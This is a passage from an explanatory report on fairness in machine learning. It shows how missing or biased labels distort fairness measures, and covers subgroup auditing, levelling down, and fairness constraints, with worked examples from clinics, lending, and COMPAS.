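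*Fairness On The Ground* (2021) points out that popular fairness measures, such as equal false positive rates, implicitly rely on the test labels being correct. Papers on these measures often acknowledge that labels may be biased but rarely measure the bias. The problem extends to positive-unlabelled (PU) learning in general. In *Evaluating the Predictive Performance of Positive-Unlabelled Classifiers*, Saunders and Freitas (2022) reviewed 51 articles proposing such classifiers and noted that many standard measures require full labels to calculate precisely. How misleading the results are depends on which positives are missing.

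### Positives missing at random within a group

Suppose a share p of the people in group a are truly positive, and each of them has the same chance, c_a, of having a label. The analyst counts everyone without a label as negative. Write TPR and FPR for the true positive rate and false positive rate that the analyst would find with true labels. As shares of the whole group, the people whom the classifier flags are then:

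- positives with a label: p × c_a × TPR
- positives without a label: p × (1 − c_a) × TPR
- negatives: (1 − p) × FPR

Labeled positives make up p × c_a of the group, so the measured true positive rate is

(p × c_a × TPR)/(p × c_a) = TPR

It is correct because the labeled positives are a random sample of all positives. Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, explain that the false positive rate and precision have no such shortcut. In measured precision, only the labeled positives count as correct, out of everyone flagged:

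measured precision = (p × c_a × TPR)/[p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR] = c_a × true precision

For the false positive rate, the apparent negatives are the true negatives plus the unlabeled positives, which together make up 1 − p × c_a of the group:

measured FPR = [FPR × (1 − p) + TPR × p × (1 − c_a)]/(1 − p × c_a)

In the clinic, where the base rate is 10% and the label frequencies are 0.8 and 0.5, the formulas give these results:

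| | Group A, true | Group A, measured | Group B, true | Group B, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 75% | 75% | 60% | 60% |
| Precision | 62.5% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| False positive rate | 5.0% | 6.5% | 6.7% | 9.5% |
| Accuracy | 93% | 92% | 90% | 89% |

Here the missing labels exaggerate the differences between the groups. The gap in precision doubles, from 12.5 to 25 percentage points, and the gap in false positive rates grows from 1.7 to about 3.

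Missing labels can also hide a difference between groups. If true precision were 50% in group A and 80% in group B, measured precision would be 40% in both (0.8 × 50% and 0.5 × 80%), and the classifier would seem to satisfy predictive parity. If flagged people are investigated for fraud, half of those investigated in group A are innocent, compared with a fifth in group B. If flagged people receive treatment, the higher precision in group B may mean that people there have to be at greater risk before the classifier flags them.

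The measured false positive rate also rises when a classifier gets better at finding positives. Suppose the clinic's developers improve the classifier so that it finds 80 of the 100 ill people in group B instead of 60, without flagging any more healthy people. Ten of the 20 newly found patients have no diagnosis, so they count as false positives, and the measured false positive rate rises from 9.5% to 10.5%. True accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, but measured accuracy stays at 89% because the other ten count as correct and offset them.

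Claesen, De Smet and colleagues (2015) warn in *Assessing Binary Classifiers Using Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* that counting unlabeled cases as negative can lead developers to select the wrong model. In group B, a program that flags nobody would have a measured accuracy of 95%, higher than either version of the classifier.

Measures of ranking have a similar problem. Jain and colleagues consider the probability that a classifier scores a random positive above a random negative, often called the AUC. If α is the share of positives among people without a label, then

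measured AUC = (1 − α) × true AUC + α/2

The last term arises because a labeled positive outranks an unlabeled positive half the time. Suppose half the people in each of two groups are ill, and the true AUC is 0.9 in both. With label frequencies of 0.8 and 0.5, α is 1/6 in the first group and 1/3 in the second, so the measured AUCs are 0.83 and 0.77. The classifier appears to rank the second group less well, even though it ranks both equally well.

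Of these measures, only the true positive rate stays accurate when positive labels are missing at random, and only if every recorded positive is real. Wang and colleagues construct a case in which group A's labels are all correct, while a quarter of group B's labels are wrong, in both directions. The classifier flags 100 of the 200 recorded positives in group A and 150 of the 300 in group B, so the measured rate is 50% in each. But the actual rate in group B is 67%, because 75 of its recorded positives are really negative. The classifier correctly leaves these unflagged, but the test counts them as misses.

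### When obvious cases are more likely to have a label

Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) observe in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* that labeled positives may be the ones that are easier to obtain or more obviously positive. A classifier trained on such labels will tend to be good at finding obvious cases, which will also make up most of any test that uses such labels.

Suppose a group has 100 severe and 100 mild cases of a disease. The classifier finds 90 of the severe cases and 20 of the mild ones. Doctors have recorded 90 of the severe cases and 10 of the mild ones. Suppose also that, among cases of the same severity, the classifier finds recorded and unrecorded ones at the same rate.

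| | Severe | Mild | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Found by the classifier | 90 | 20 | 110 |
| Recorded by doctors | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Both recorded and found | 81 | 2 | 83 |

Suppose a group has 200 ill people, but the records identify only 100 of them. A classifier finds 110 of the 200, including 83 of the 100 on record, so its true positive rate is 55% but is measured as 83%. In a second group of 200 ill people, the records are complete and the classifier finds 166, which is also 83%. A test of equal opportunity shows no gap between the groups, although the real gap is 28 percentage points. The classifier misses 90 ill people in the first group and 34 in the second, but only 17 of those 90 are recorded as ill.

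The size of the error follows from splitting the positives into recorded and unrecorded ones:

measured TPR − true TPR = (1 − c_a) × (TPR among recorded positives − TPR among unrecorded positives)

The classifier finds 83% of the recorded cases and 27% of the unrecorded ones (9 severe and 18 mild out of 100). Half of all cases are unrecorded, so the error is half of the 56-point difference, or 28 points. The label frequency alone isn't enough to predict this error. If doctors had recorded 50 severe and 50 mild cases, the label frequency would still be one half, but the measured rate would be the correct 55%.

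Testing on the same records can also make a worse classifier look better. Suppose a rival classifier finds 80 severe and 60 mild cases, or 70% of all cases. It finds only 78% of the recorded cases (72 severe and 6 mild), so a developer who relies on the test will prefer the first classifier, even though it finds 30 fewer ill people.

Corrections that assume labels are missing at random also fail here. If the first classifier flags 40 healthy people as well as the 110 ill ones, its true precision is 110/150, or 73%. Its measured precision is 83/150, or 55%. The correction divides measured precision by the label frequency of 0.5, which gives an impossible 111%.

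Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) show in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* that a test understates the share of positives a classifier misses whenever the classifier is less likely to flag an unrecorded positive than a recorded one. In the example, the classifier flags 27% of unrecorded positives and 83% of recorded ones. The researchers think a classifier is unlikely in practice to flag unrecorded positives at a higher rate than recorded ones.

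### Rearrest as a stand-in for reoffending

Fogliato and colleagues applied their analysis to COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. Tests of COMPAS use rearrest as the label, so they count people who reoffend without being caught as people who did not reoffend. To simplify the mathematics, the researchers assumed that there were no false arrests and that only white defendants had unrecorded offences. They acknowledged that these assumptions are implausible and extended the results to cases where both groups have unrecorded offences.

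In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS had a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate for Black defendants than for white defendants. Some people attributed these gaps to different rates of reoffending. Fogliato and colleagues considered the case where both groups reoffended at the same rate, which would mean that 12% of white defendants had reoffended without being arrested. They found that the gaps would be larger than they appeared for most ways of dividing that 12% between high and low scores.

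Unrecorded offences can't have exaggerated both gaps. For white defendants, the measured false positive rate was 23%, and COMPAS missed 48% of recorded reoffenders. The true gap in false positive rates could be smaller than the measured one only if COMPAS had classed fewer than 23% of the unrecorded reoffenders as high risk, whereas the true gap in the share of reoffenders missed could be smaller only if it had classed more than 52% of them as high risk.

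COMPAS looked fair on another measure, calibration, which requires people with the same score to reoffend at the same rate whatever their group. But only 20 unrecorded white reoffenders, all with a score of 8 out of 10, would have been enough for it to fail one statistical test of calibration. With a limit on how many could have the same score, the number needed rose to 30. The AUC was about 0.69 for both groups, but if 5% of white defendants were unrecorded reoffenders, the true value for white defendants could be between 0.63 and 0.76.

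A finding of bias can be just as easy to overturn. On sentencing data from Pennsylvania, the researchers' own risk score seemed to overestimate the risk for white offenders. It would pass the same calibration test if 1,001 of the 31,607 white offenders, or 6.9% of all white reoffenders, had reoffended without being arrested. In both analyses, the researchers looked for the pattern of unrecorded offences that would most easily change the finding. They did not estimate how many offences went unrecorded.

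### Tests that compare flawed and better labels

A few datasets contain both flawed and more reliable labels, so researchers can check how much the choice of test labels matters. *ABCFair* (2024) used one such dataset, on school performance, to compare methods for making classifiers fairer. All the methods learned from the biased labels. Fairer classifiers were less accurate when tested on the biased labels, as developers usually expect, but more accurate when tested on the unbiased labels. Methods that did better in the test with biased labels did worse in the test with unbiased labels.

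*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) describes a similar hiring result from Sariola and colleagues, who used data from a large study of age discrimination. After they equalized the groups' base rates in the data, their classifiers looked unbiased on conventional measures. But when they corrected the label bias in the test data, a disparity of 10 percentage points remained.

Flawed labels can also do harm before the final test, when developers choose the classifier's threshold using a separate set of cases, the validation set. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) examined this step in models that classify breast density from mammograms. When the largest group's training labels were biased and the model could tell the groups apart, that group's true positive rate fell only slightly if the validation labels were clean. If the validation labels were biased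 too, that rate fell to 0.518, and the rates of the two smaller groups fell by about 0.10.

When the bias affected one of the smaller groups instead, that group's true positive rate dropped even with clean validation labels, because the model itself had learned the error. The underdiagnosis experiments in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* could reveal such losses because they tested every model on clean labels. In one of those experiments, accuracy also fell significantly for the group whose training labels were correct. The researchers suspect that the model learned a separate rule for each group, which left fewer examples for learning each rule.

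### Testing only on people who were accepted

With selective labels, a common approach is to train and test only on people whose outcomes are known. Lenders call this the "known good-bad" approach, according to *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021). They also use "reject inference", where they estimate how refused applicants would have behaved and include them in the analysis. Valdrighi and colleagues show how each approach can hide unfairness.

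Suppose a bank has 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and 60 in each group would repay a loan. It accepts 50 applicants from group A, of whom 40 repay, and 10 from group B, of whom 8 repay. The true positive rate is 40/60, or 67%, in group A and 8/60, or 13%, in group B. An analyst who sees only accepted applicants can't detect this gap, because everyone in that sample was accepted and the measured true positive rate is 100% in both groups, however the bank makes its decisions.

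Valdrighi and colleagues also consider two other definitions of fairness. Accuracy parity requires the share of correct decisions to be equal across groups, where a correct decision means accepting someone who would repay or refusing someone who would not. Qualification parity requires the same share of each group to be able to repay. This describes the applicants, but the bank's decisions can change it over time, for example by helping people build a credit history. Under both definitions, there can be no gap between groups among accepted applicants even when there is one among all applicants.

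Now suppose the bank uses a model to fill in the missing labels. For group A, the model predicts that 20 of the 50 refused applicants would have repaid, which is correct. For group B, it predicts that only 4 of the 90 refused applicants would have repaid, when 52 would have.

| | True, A and B | Accepted only, A and B | Labels filled in, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 67% and 13% | 100% and 100% | 67% and 67% |
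| Correct decisions | 70% and 46% | 80% and 80% | 70% and 94% |
| Able to repay | 60% and 60% | 80% and 80% | 60% and 12% |

With the labels filled in, the bank appears to satisfy equal opportunity exactly. It also seems to make better decisions about group B than about group A, because the analysis counts most of the good applicants the bank refused as people who would have defaulted.

Valdrighi and colleagues derive the error in general. Let r_a be the share of group a that the bank refuses, and let ε_a be the average of the predicted label minus the true label among those refused. A negative ε_a means that the model underestimates them. For qualification parity,

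measured gap = true gap + (r_A × ε_A − r_B × ε_B)

For accuracy parity, the sign of the added term is reversed:

measured gap = true gap − (r_A × ε_A − r_B × ε_B)

In the example, ε_A is 0 and ε_B is (4 − 52)/90, or −0.53. Multiplying ε_B by the refusal rate of 0.9 gives −0.48, so the added term is 0.48. This term changes a true gap of zero in the ability to repay into a measured gap of 48 points, and a gap of 24 points in correct decisions into −24 points.

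For equal opportunity, the error multiplies each group's true positive rate:

measured TPR = true TPR × (1 − r_a × ε_a/q_a)

q_a is the share of the group labeled as able to repay after the model has filled in the missing labels. In group B it is 12%, so the multiplier is 1 + 0.48/0.12, or 5, which raises the true positive rate from 13% to 67%. A modest prediction error can therefore have a large effect in a group that the bank mostly refuses. An algorithm that minimizes the measured gap could also use this error to shrink it without changing the true gap.

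The true gap in accuracy or qualification parity is guaranteed to be at most 0.05 if the measured gap and the added term are each at most 0.025. The conditions for equal opportunity are stricter. But nobody can observe ε_a directly, because it concerns refused applicants. Valdrighi and colleagues estimate it from accepted applicants, giving more weight to those who resemble the refused. This requires that everyone the bank might refuse had some chance of acceptance in an earlier round. The estimate becomes less reliable the more accepted and refused applicants differ.

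Their algorithm, SELLF, learns by trial and error which people to accept. It maximizes a reward, minus one penalty for the measured gap and another if the people it refuses become too unlike those it accepted earlier. The researchers tested it in three simulations. These took people's initial characteristics from real data but used invented rules for how people change. In the lending simulation, for example, a borrower's credit score rises one step after repayment and falls one step after a default.

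The table shows the average true gap for SELLF and for other algorithms. PPO optimizes only for reward. Three others are designed to be fair but measure fairness only among accepted people, and another uses the true labels, which would be impossible in practice.

| Simulation and definition | PPO | Fairness measured among accepted | True labels supplied | SELLF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending, equal opportunity | 0.38 | 0.30–0.41 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
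| Bail, accuracy parity | 0.09 | 0.06–0.13 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| School program, qualification parity | 0.15 | 0.14–0.18 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

In the lending simulation, the three algorithms that measured fairness among accepted people were little fairer than PPO, and one was less fair. The gap they measured was always zero, so they had nothing to correct. SELLF's actual gap was far smaller (0.03 in the results table, though the paper's text gives 0.05), but its fairness reduced its gains. Starting from 1,000 units, PPO gained 625 and SELLF gained 246. The algorithm with the true labels gained 157, less than SELLF because it accepted fewer applicants.

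SELLF did not always perform best. In the lending simulation with accuracy parity, its average gap was 0.07, compared with 0.04 for PPO. The researchers suggest that SELLF may have accepted too many people who later defaulted, in order to learn more about applicants it would otherwise have refused. No algorithm reduced the gap in the school simulation to the target of 0.05, partly because students' initial circumstances mattered more than the decisions. In the bail simulation with equal opportunity, two algorithms reached a gap of zero by jailing everyone.

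The researchers trained each algorithm only once and ran it ten times, so we can't tell how much the results would vary with retraining. A real bank couldn't check the true gap as the researchers did, because it wouldn't have labels for the applicants it refused.

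## Which harms disappear when results are averaged over large groups?

An average over a large population can hide a group that the classifier serves badly, even when every label in the test data is correct.

Suppose developers test a classifier on 10,000 people whose true labels they know. One group has 1,000 members, of whom 200 are truly positive. In a new version of the classifier, this group's true positive rate falls from 83% to 55%. The classifier now finds 110 of the 200 positives instead of 166, so it misses 56 more people. If nothing else changes, aggregate accuracy falls by 56/10,000, or 0.56 of a percentage point. In general,

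loss of aggregate accuracy = group's share of the population × its base rate × fall in its true positive rate

which here is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.28 = 0.0056. For a rare condition the loss is smaller still. If only 1% of the group were positive, a classifier that went from finding all of them to finding none would lose 0.1 of a point.

A slight improvement elsewhere can cancel the loss in aggregate accuracy. If the other 9,000 people have the same base rate, 7,200 of them are negative. Cutting their false positive rate by about 0.8 of a percentage point removes 56 false alarms, which leaves aggregate accuracy unchanged. The pooled true positive rate is more sensitive, but it falls only from 83% to 80.2%, because nine tenths of the positives are among these 9,000 people, whose true positive rate did not change.

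### Combinations of attributes

Reporting results separately by sex and by ethnic group would expose many such losses, but not all. The table shows how many true positives a hypothetical classifier finds.

| | Majority ethnic group | Minority ethnic group | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,240 of 1,600 (77.5%) | 360 of 400 (90%) | 1,600 of 2,000 (80%) |
| Women | 360 of 400 (90%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 400 of 500 (80%) |
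| Both | 1,600 of 2,000 (80%) | 400 of 500 (80%) | 2,000 of 2,500 (80%) |

The classifier satisfies equal opportunity by sex and by ethnicity, yet it finds only 40 of the 100 positives among minority women. At the average rate it would find 80. It finds 40 more than the average rate would give among majority women, which brings the rate for all women up to the average, and 40 more among minority men, which does the same for the minority as a whole.

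*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) named this problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favor one party. In the paper's extreme example, a classifier flags only Black men and white women. If the four combinations of race and sex are equally common, it flags half of each sex and half of each race, but no Black women and no white men. The problem can occur without any intent to discriminate.

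Their remedy, subgroup fairness, applies a definition of fairness to a large collection of subgroups that protected attributes such as race, sex and age can define. For false positive rates (FPR), the requirement is that, for every subgroup g in the collection,

P(g, Y = 0) × |FPR of everyone − FPR of g| ≤ γ

The first factor is the share of the whole population that is in g and truly negative, and γ is the amount of unfairness allowed. A version for true positive rates uses Y = 1 instead.

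Because the formula multiplies the gap by the subgroup's size, a classifier can pass despite a large gap in a small subgroup. Suppose the 2,500 positives in the table come from a population of 25,000. Minority women who are positive make up 0.4% of that population, and their true positive rate is 40 points below average, which gives 0.004 × 0.4 = 0.0016. Majority men get the same value, although their rate is only 2.5 points below average, because in both groups the classifier correctly identifies 40 fewer people than it would at the average rate. With γ at 0.005, this classifier passes. Kearns and colleagues accept such gaps because nobody can estimate rates precisely for very small subgroups.

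The collection also has to exclude arbitrary sets of people, since any imperfect classifier is unfair to the set of people it misclassifies. Even a sensible collection can be large, as 20 yes-or-no attributes produce over a million combinations. Kearns and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no fast algorithm can find the unfair subgroup in every case. Auditors can instead train a second model to predict the classifier's decisions from protected attributes alone, among people who are truly negative. If the second model succeeds, the people it picks out form a subgroup with an unusual false positive rate, but an unfair subgroup may still exist if it fails.

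One way to train a fairer classifier is to repeat two steps over many rounds. One algorithm looks for the worst-treated subgroup, then another retrains the classifier with a penalty for that subgroup's gap. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) tested this method on four datasets in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*. On data about violent crime in 1,994 US communities, it cut the largest unfairness from 0.026 to under 0.005, while the error rate rose from 12% to 16%. For a subgroup with a weight of 10% in the unfairness formula, that means the gap fell from 26 percentage points to under 5.

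They also tested a method that equalized false positive rates for only one attribute at a time. On three of the four datasets, it left much more subgroup unfairness than the method designed for subgroups. On the fourth, a dataset of law students, making the classifier fair on single attributes also made it fair to subgroups with almost no further adjustment. The researchers measured all this on the training data, so the results show that the problem occurs in real data but not how well the remedy works on new cases.

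### Scores that are accurate for every subgroup

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) develops a similar idea for scores. A calibrated score can be read as a probability, so about 70% of the people who score 0.7 are positive. A lender can use scores that are calibrated for a group and still treat members of that group badly. If half the group has a 90% chance of repaying and half has a 10% chance, a score of 0.5 for everyone is calibrated, but it doesn't distinguish the good borrowers from the rest.

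Multicalibration closes this loophole by requiring calibration within every set in a large collection C. For every set of people in C and every score v,

|average true probability among members of the set with score v − v| ≤ α

where α is a small tolerance, and the full definition makes an exception for scores that very few members have. If some simple rule in the collection picks out the good borrowers, their scores must now be close to 0.9. The sets can overlap and need not involve race or sex at all. To achieve multicalibration, an algorithm looks for a set and a score where the average is wrong, corrects those scores, and repeats until it finds no more errors.

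Unlike requiring equal error rates, multicalibration reduces accuracy very little, because each correction moves scores closer to the true probabilities. But the guarantee covers only groups above a minimum size. Halving that size multiplies the researchers' bound on the number of training examples by about 2.8.

### Why these definitions need true labels

Both definitions use the true label Y, which the auditor in the first paper receives as an input. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues state that their method addresses discrimination that arises while an algorithm learns and does not deal with unfair data.

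Measured against the clinic's records, a classifier that flags exactly the patients whom the clinic's doctors have diagnosed has a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero in every subgroup, however small. It therefore passes any test of subgroup fairness that uses those records, although it finds 80% of ill people in group A and 50% in group B. A perfect classifier, which flags all the ill and nobody else, would appear to have a false positive rate of 2.2% in group A (20/920) and 5.3% in group B (50/950), because the records count undiagnosed ill patients as healthy.

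Multicalibration on such records makes scores match the probability of diagnosis, not of illness. In the earlier example, two patients had the same risk of illness, but the patient in group A had a 0.32 chance of being diagnosed and the patient in group B had a 0.20 chance. A model that ignores group might give both a score of 0.26, and a threshold of 0.25 would flag both. Multicalibration for groups A and B would correct the scores to 0.32 and 0.20, so the classifier would no longer flag the patient from group B. Checking smaller subgroups helps only if the labels are right for those subgroups.

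### Broad racial categories

Auditors can't examine subgroups that their data don't distinguish. US health records often code both Indian and Chinese patients as "Asian". In *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023) used records in which patients could choose a more specific category. The data covered 418,000 visits by 201,000 patients to one Boston emergency department, with four broad groups and 26 narrower ones.

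The researchers tested two existing risk scores and three models of their own. The models predicted whether a patient would be hospitalized, would die or need intensive care, or would return within 72 hours. For each outcome, they compared four performance measures, including false positive and false negative rates. In 9 of the 12 combinations of outcome and measure, performance varied more among the narrower groups within a broad group than among the four broad groups, sometimes more than twice as much.

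The database counts Brazilian patients as White, but their predictions were significantly worse than those for White patients as a whole on all three outcomes. The hospitalization model underestimated Brazilian patients' risk, so it missed more of those whom doctors went on to admit. The hospitalization label is based on a doctor's decision to admit someone, and that decision may differ between equally ill patients.

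Estimates for smaller groups vary more, which could have exaggerated the differences among narrow groups. Movva and colleagues therefore reduced the broad groups' samples to the average size of the narrow groups' samples and repeated the comparison. Variation within broad groups was still larger for the same nine combinations. The models also did not generally perform worse for smaller groups. The narrow groups differed in their symptoms, in how often the outcomes occurred, and in how well particular symptoms predicted them.

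These figures come from simple models at a single hospital. Because 92% of White patients and 83% of Black patients gave only the broad category, the results may miss further differences among them. Attributes other than race and sex can also matter, as being a parent did in Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model.

### Equality by making one group worse off

A fairness gap is a summary too, because it reduces two groups' results to the difference between them. The clinic's true positive rates were 75% in group A and 60% in group B. Suppose the developers lower the threshold for group B until the classifier finds 65 of the 100 ill people there, and decide that lowering it further would cause too many false alarms. To close the remaining 10-point gap, they raise the threshold for group A until the classifier finds only 65 ill people there too. Ten more ill people in group A go without an examination,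 and nobody in group B gains. Together, the two changes reduce the gap from 15 points to zero. If the higher threshold also prevents ten false alarms in group A, aggregate accuracy stays the same after the second change, so it doesn't show the harm either.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, use "levelling down" to mean achieving equality by making every group worse off, or by bringing better-off groups down to the level of the worst-off. It can happen because equal opportunity requires the groups' true positive rates to match but doesn't set their level. Both rates could be 90%, 65% or zero. Developers usually pick the most accurate classifier that meets the requirement. Reversing the model's least certain predictions, which exist in both groups, equalizes the rates with the smallest loss of accuracy. Raising group B all the way to group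 A's level would mean reversing more confident predictions, which would reduce accuracy further.

Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two widely used fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In both, the better-off group got worse results while the worse-off group improved. They point out that reports usually give only the gap between groups, which does not show such a drop. They propose instead that a classifier be required to reach a minimum rate in every group, which gives developers no reason to reduce a rate already above it.

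The levelling down they object to is a loss to a better-off group that helps nobody. If the clinic can offer only 240 examinations, giving more of them to group B means giving fewer to group A. Group A's loss is not levelling down in this sense, because it makes group B's gain possible.

### An audit with incomplete demographic data

*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) examined how often subgroups defined by both race and sex end up worse off when a classifier becomes fairer by race or sex. The missing data were people's race and sex, and the study treated the outcome labels as correct. It used four prediction tasks from a US census survey, including income and employment, and repeated the audit for 560 combinations of task, data split and random seed (a number that sets the random choices in a run).

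Each audit compared ordinary training with four methods meant to make a classifier fairer. One of them, threshold optimization, uses the group-specific thresholds of Hardt and colleagues to achieve equalized odds. Tomar hid some or all of the race and sex labels from these methods but kept them for the evaluation. The study could therefore measure how missing labels changed which method an audit would recommend, but not how they would degrade the evaluation itself.

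For comparison, Tomar also calculated how much the results changed when someone simply reran the audit with complete labels and a different seed:

| Event | Frequency | Frequency in reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended method changes when labels are hidden | 37.3% | 53.8% |
| Combined subgroup gets worse, all methods | 69.9% | 55.0% |
| Same, without threshold optimization | 46.9% | 55.0% |
| Same, threshold optimization only | 94.2% | 55.0% |
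| Same, threshold optimization with little loss of accuracy | 61.7% | 55.0% |
| Different subgroup is worst off after threshold optimization | 73.4% | 58.4% |

The second row covers 31,154 cases in which a method reduced a gap by race or sex by at least one percentage point. In 69.9% of them, the gap among combined subgroups grew by at least a point or the accuracy of the worst-off subgroup fell by at least half a point. However, two ordinary models that differed only in their seed produced the same pattern 55.0% of the time. In a subgroup of 161 people, roughly the median size, a single extra mistake lowers accuracy by 0.6 of a point, which is enough to cross the half-point threshold.

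Threshold optimization accounts for almost all of the excess. However, only 1.7% of its cases met the study's condition for recommending a method on equalized odds, which was accuracy within a point of ordinary training. Among these 256 cases, the frequency was 61.7% (95% confidence interval 53.5% to 70.1%), so they can't be distinguished from reruns. The 94.2% figure comes mostly from classifiers that an auditor following this rule would reject.

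The harm was spread across subgroups. Threshold optimization reduced accuracy by 13.3 points for both the whole population and the worst-off subgroup. When positives and negatives were weighted equally, the loss was 5.7 points for the population and 3.2 for the worst-off subgroup. Tomar concludes that this was a stronger form of levelling down than usual, because every subgroup lost a similar amount.

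One effect did exceed the variation between reruns. Among the cases where threshold optimization made a combined subgroup worse, the worst-off subgroup changed in 73.4%, which was 15 percentage points more often than in reruns. Reporting only the worst group's accuracy can hide this change. If the lowest accuracy is 60% for minority women before an intervention and 60% for majority men afterwards, the reported figure stays the same even though a different group is now worst off.

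The reruns changed both the sample of people and the random steps in training, so they overstate the effect of the random seed alone. If the sample had stayed the same, the effect of hidden labels on recommendations might have been more noticeable. But the comparison is a fair guide for anyone who has one audit report and wonders whether a second would agree.

### How small a subgroup can an audit check?

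Small subgroups give noisy estimates, which is a reasonable objection to checking many of them. If a classifier finds 40 of 100 positives among minority women, a 95% confidence interval for its true positive rate runs from about 31% to 50%, clearly below the average of 80%. If it finds 4 of 10, the interval runs from about 17% to 69%. The precision of the estimate depends on the number of positives in the subgroup, not its total size. Missing labels reduce that number. If doctors had diagnosed half of the 100 positives, only 50 would be available for the test.

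Testing many subgroups also produces false alarms. An auditor who tests 78 subgroups at the usual 5% level should expect about four even if the classifier treats them all equally. Movva and colleagues applied a stricter standard to each test, which prevents most false alarms but makes real gaps in small subgroups harder to detect.

*KAISEN* (2026), a tool for auditing clinical risk models, comes with estimates of how often a test would detect a true gap of 5 percentage points:

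| People per group | Chance of detecting the gap |
|---|---|
| 500 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 15% |
| 2,000 | 26% |
| 4,000 | 45% |
| 8,000 | 73% |
| 12,000 | 88% |

All 78 subgroups in one benchmark had fewer than 8,000 patients. The median was 308, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30. An audit of these subgroups would usually miss a gap of 5 points. Larger gaps can be detected with fewer people. In a simulation in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a gap of 15 points was statistically detectable in about 95% of runs with 120 people in the subgroup, but in only 9% of runs with five.

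If a subgroup is too small, no result from it can be conclusive. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) gives a way to calculate the minimum size. Suppose a bank refuses half of all applicants. Four applicants from one subgroup would all be refused by chance one time in 16, or about 6%, so even four refusals out of four would not meet the 5% standard for statistical significance.

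Statistical models can improve estimates for small groups by using data from related groups. Herlihy and Dudík (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, found this approach considerably more accurate than estimating each subgroup separately, especially for small subgroups. The gain depends on the structure the model assumes. In the table of men and women above, a model that adds the effects of sex and ethnicity would estimate 80% for minority women, instead of 40%. Herlihy and Dudík test whether a given structure fits the data, but that test also needs enough people to detect a poor fit.

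Noise is therefore a good reason to distrust a single alarming figure, as the reruns in Tomar's study confirm, but it doesn't justify leaving small subgroups out of an audit. Tomar notes that New York City's rules for auditing hiring software allow auditors to exclude categories with less than 2% of the data. In a dataset of 100,000 applicants, that could remove a group of 1,900, which is large enough to reveal a substantial gap. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends publishing each subgroup's size and the smallest gap that the audit could have detected, and counting a subgroup without a significant result as unresolved rather than fairly treated. If someone suspects harm in a subgroup too small to test, auditors can still examine which features the classifier uses and how staff act on its decisions.

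## Does enforcing a fairness definition on biased labels help or harm?

Developers can build a fairness definition into training as a constraint. The learning algorithm then looks for the classifier with the fewest errors among those that satisfy the definition. It uses the training labels both to count errors and to check fairness, so labels that miss many actual positives in one group distort both calculations. The constraint may still improve the classifier or harm it further, depending on the definition and how the labels are wrong.

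### How much harm the missing positives do

Ceccon and colleagues measured how biased labels affect classifiers trained without a fairness constraint. In seven public datasets, they relabeled some of the disadvantaged group's positives as negative in the training data but left the test data unchanged. They used one dataset twice, with different groups, for a total of eight comparisons. In a separate experiment, they kept the original labels and removed the whole disadvantaged group from the training data. The table shows the group's true positive rate on the test data, averaged over ten runs. The last two rows come from neural networks trained on medical images, and the others come from logistic regression.

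| Positive class, disadvantaged group | Labels unchanged | 20% of positives relabeled | 80% relabeled | Group removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, women | 53% | 40% | 7% | 41% |
| High income, unmarried people | 29% | 22% | 3% | 37% |
| No reoffending, Black defendants | 68% | 55% | 11% | 72% |
| Low violent crime, non-white communities | 57% | 50% | 25% | 63% |
| Employment, non-white people | 79% | 77% | 69% | 78% |
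| Good credit, people aged 25 or under | 82% | 78% | 60% | 85% |
| Chest disease, women | 44% | 40% | 18% | 39% |
| Skin tumor, people with dark skin | 61% | 53% | 48% | 58% |

Relabeling a fifth of the group's positives lowered the true positive rate by 2 to 13 percentage points, and relabeling four fifths lowered it by 10 to 57. Removing the group from the training data did much less harm, and the rate rose in four of the eight rows. In seven rows, models trained without the group found more of its positives than models trained with 20% of its positives mislabeled. The gap between the groups' true positive rates was also smaller in six rows when the group was removed, but the difference in the gap exceeded its standard deviation across runs only for unmarried people.

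Leaving a group out of training can work when features relate to the true label in the same way in both groups. Blum and Stangl point out that if the best classifier for group A is also the best for group B, developers can train on group A alone and ignore the biased labels. Ceccon and colleagues warn against treating their own results as a reason to neglect inclusion, and suggest using scarce, well-labeled data on disadvantaged groups first for testing.

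The row on Black defendants comes from the COMPAS data. When the researchers relabeled 80% of Black defendants' positives, the true positive rate for white defendants also fell, from 85% to 33%, although their labels had not changed. The model did not use race, and its other features only weakly predicted race, so the errors affected both groups. When all of Black defendants' positives were relabeled, the two groups' true positive rates were 22% and 7%. The gap was 15 points, compared with 17 for the original model, so the new model is slightly fairer by equal opportunity alone, even though it finds far fewer of the positives in both groups.

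### How equal opportunity can undo the damage

Blum and Stangl proved that a fairness constraint can make a classifier more accurate when one group's positives are mislabeled. They start with the most accurate classifier the features allow, which still makes some mistakes.

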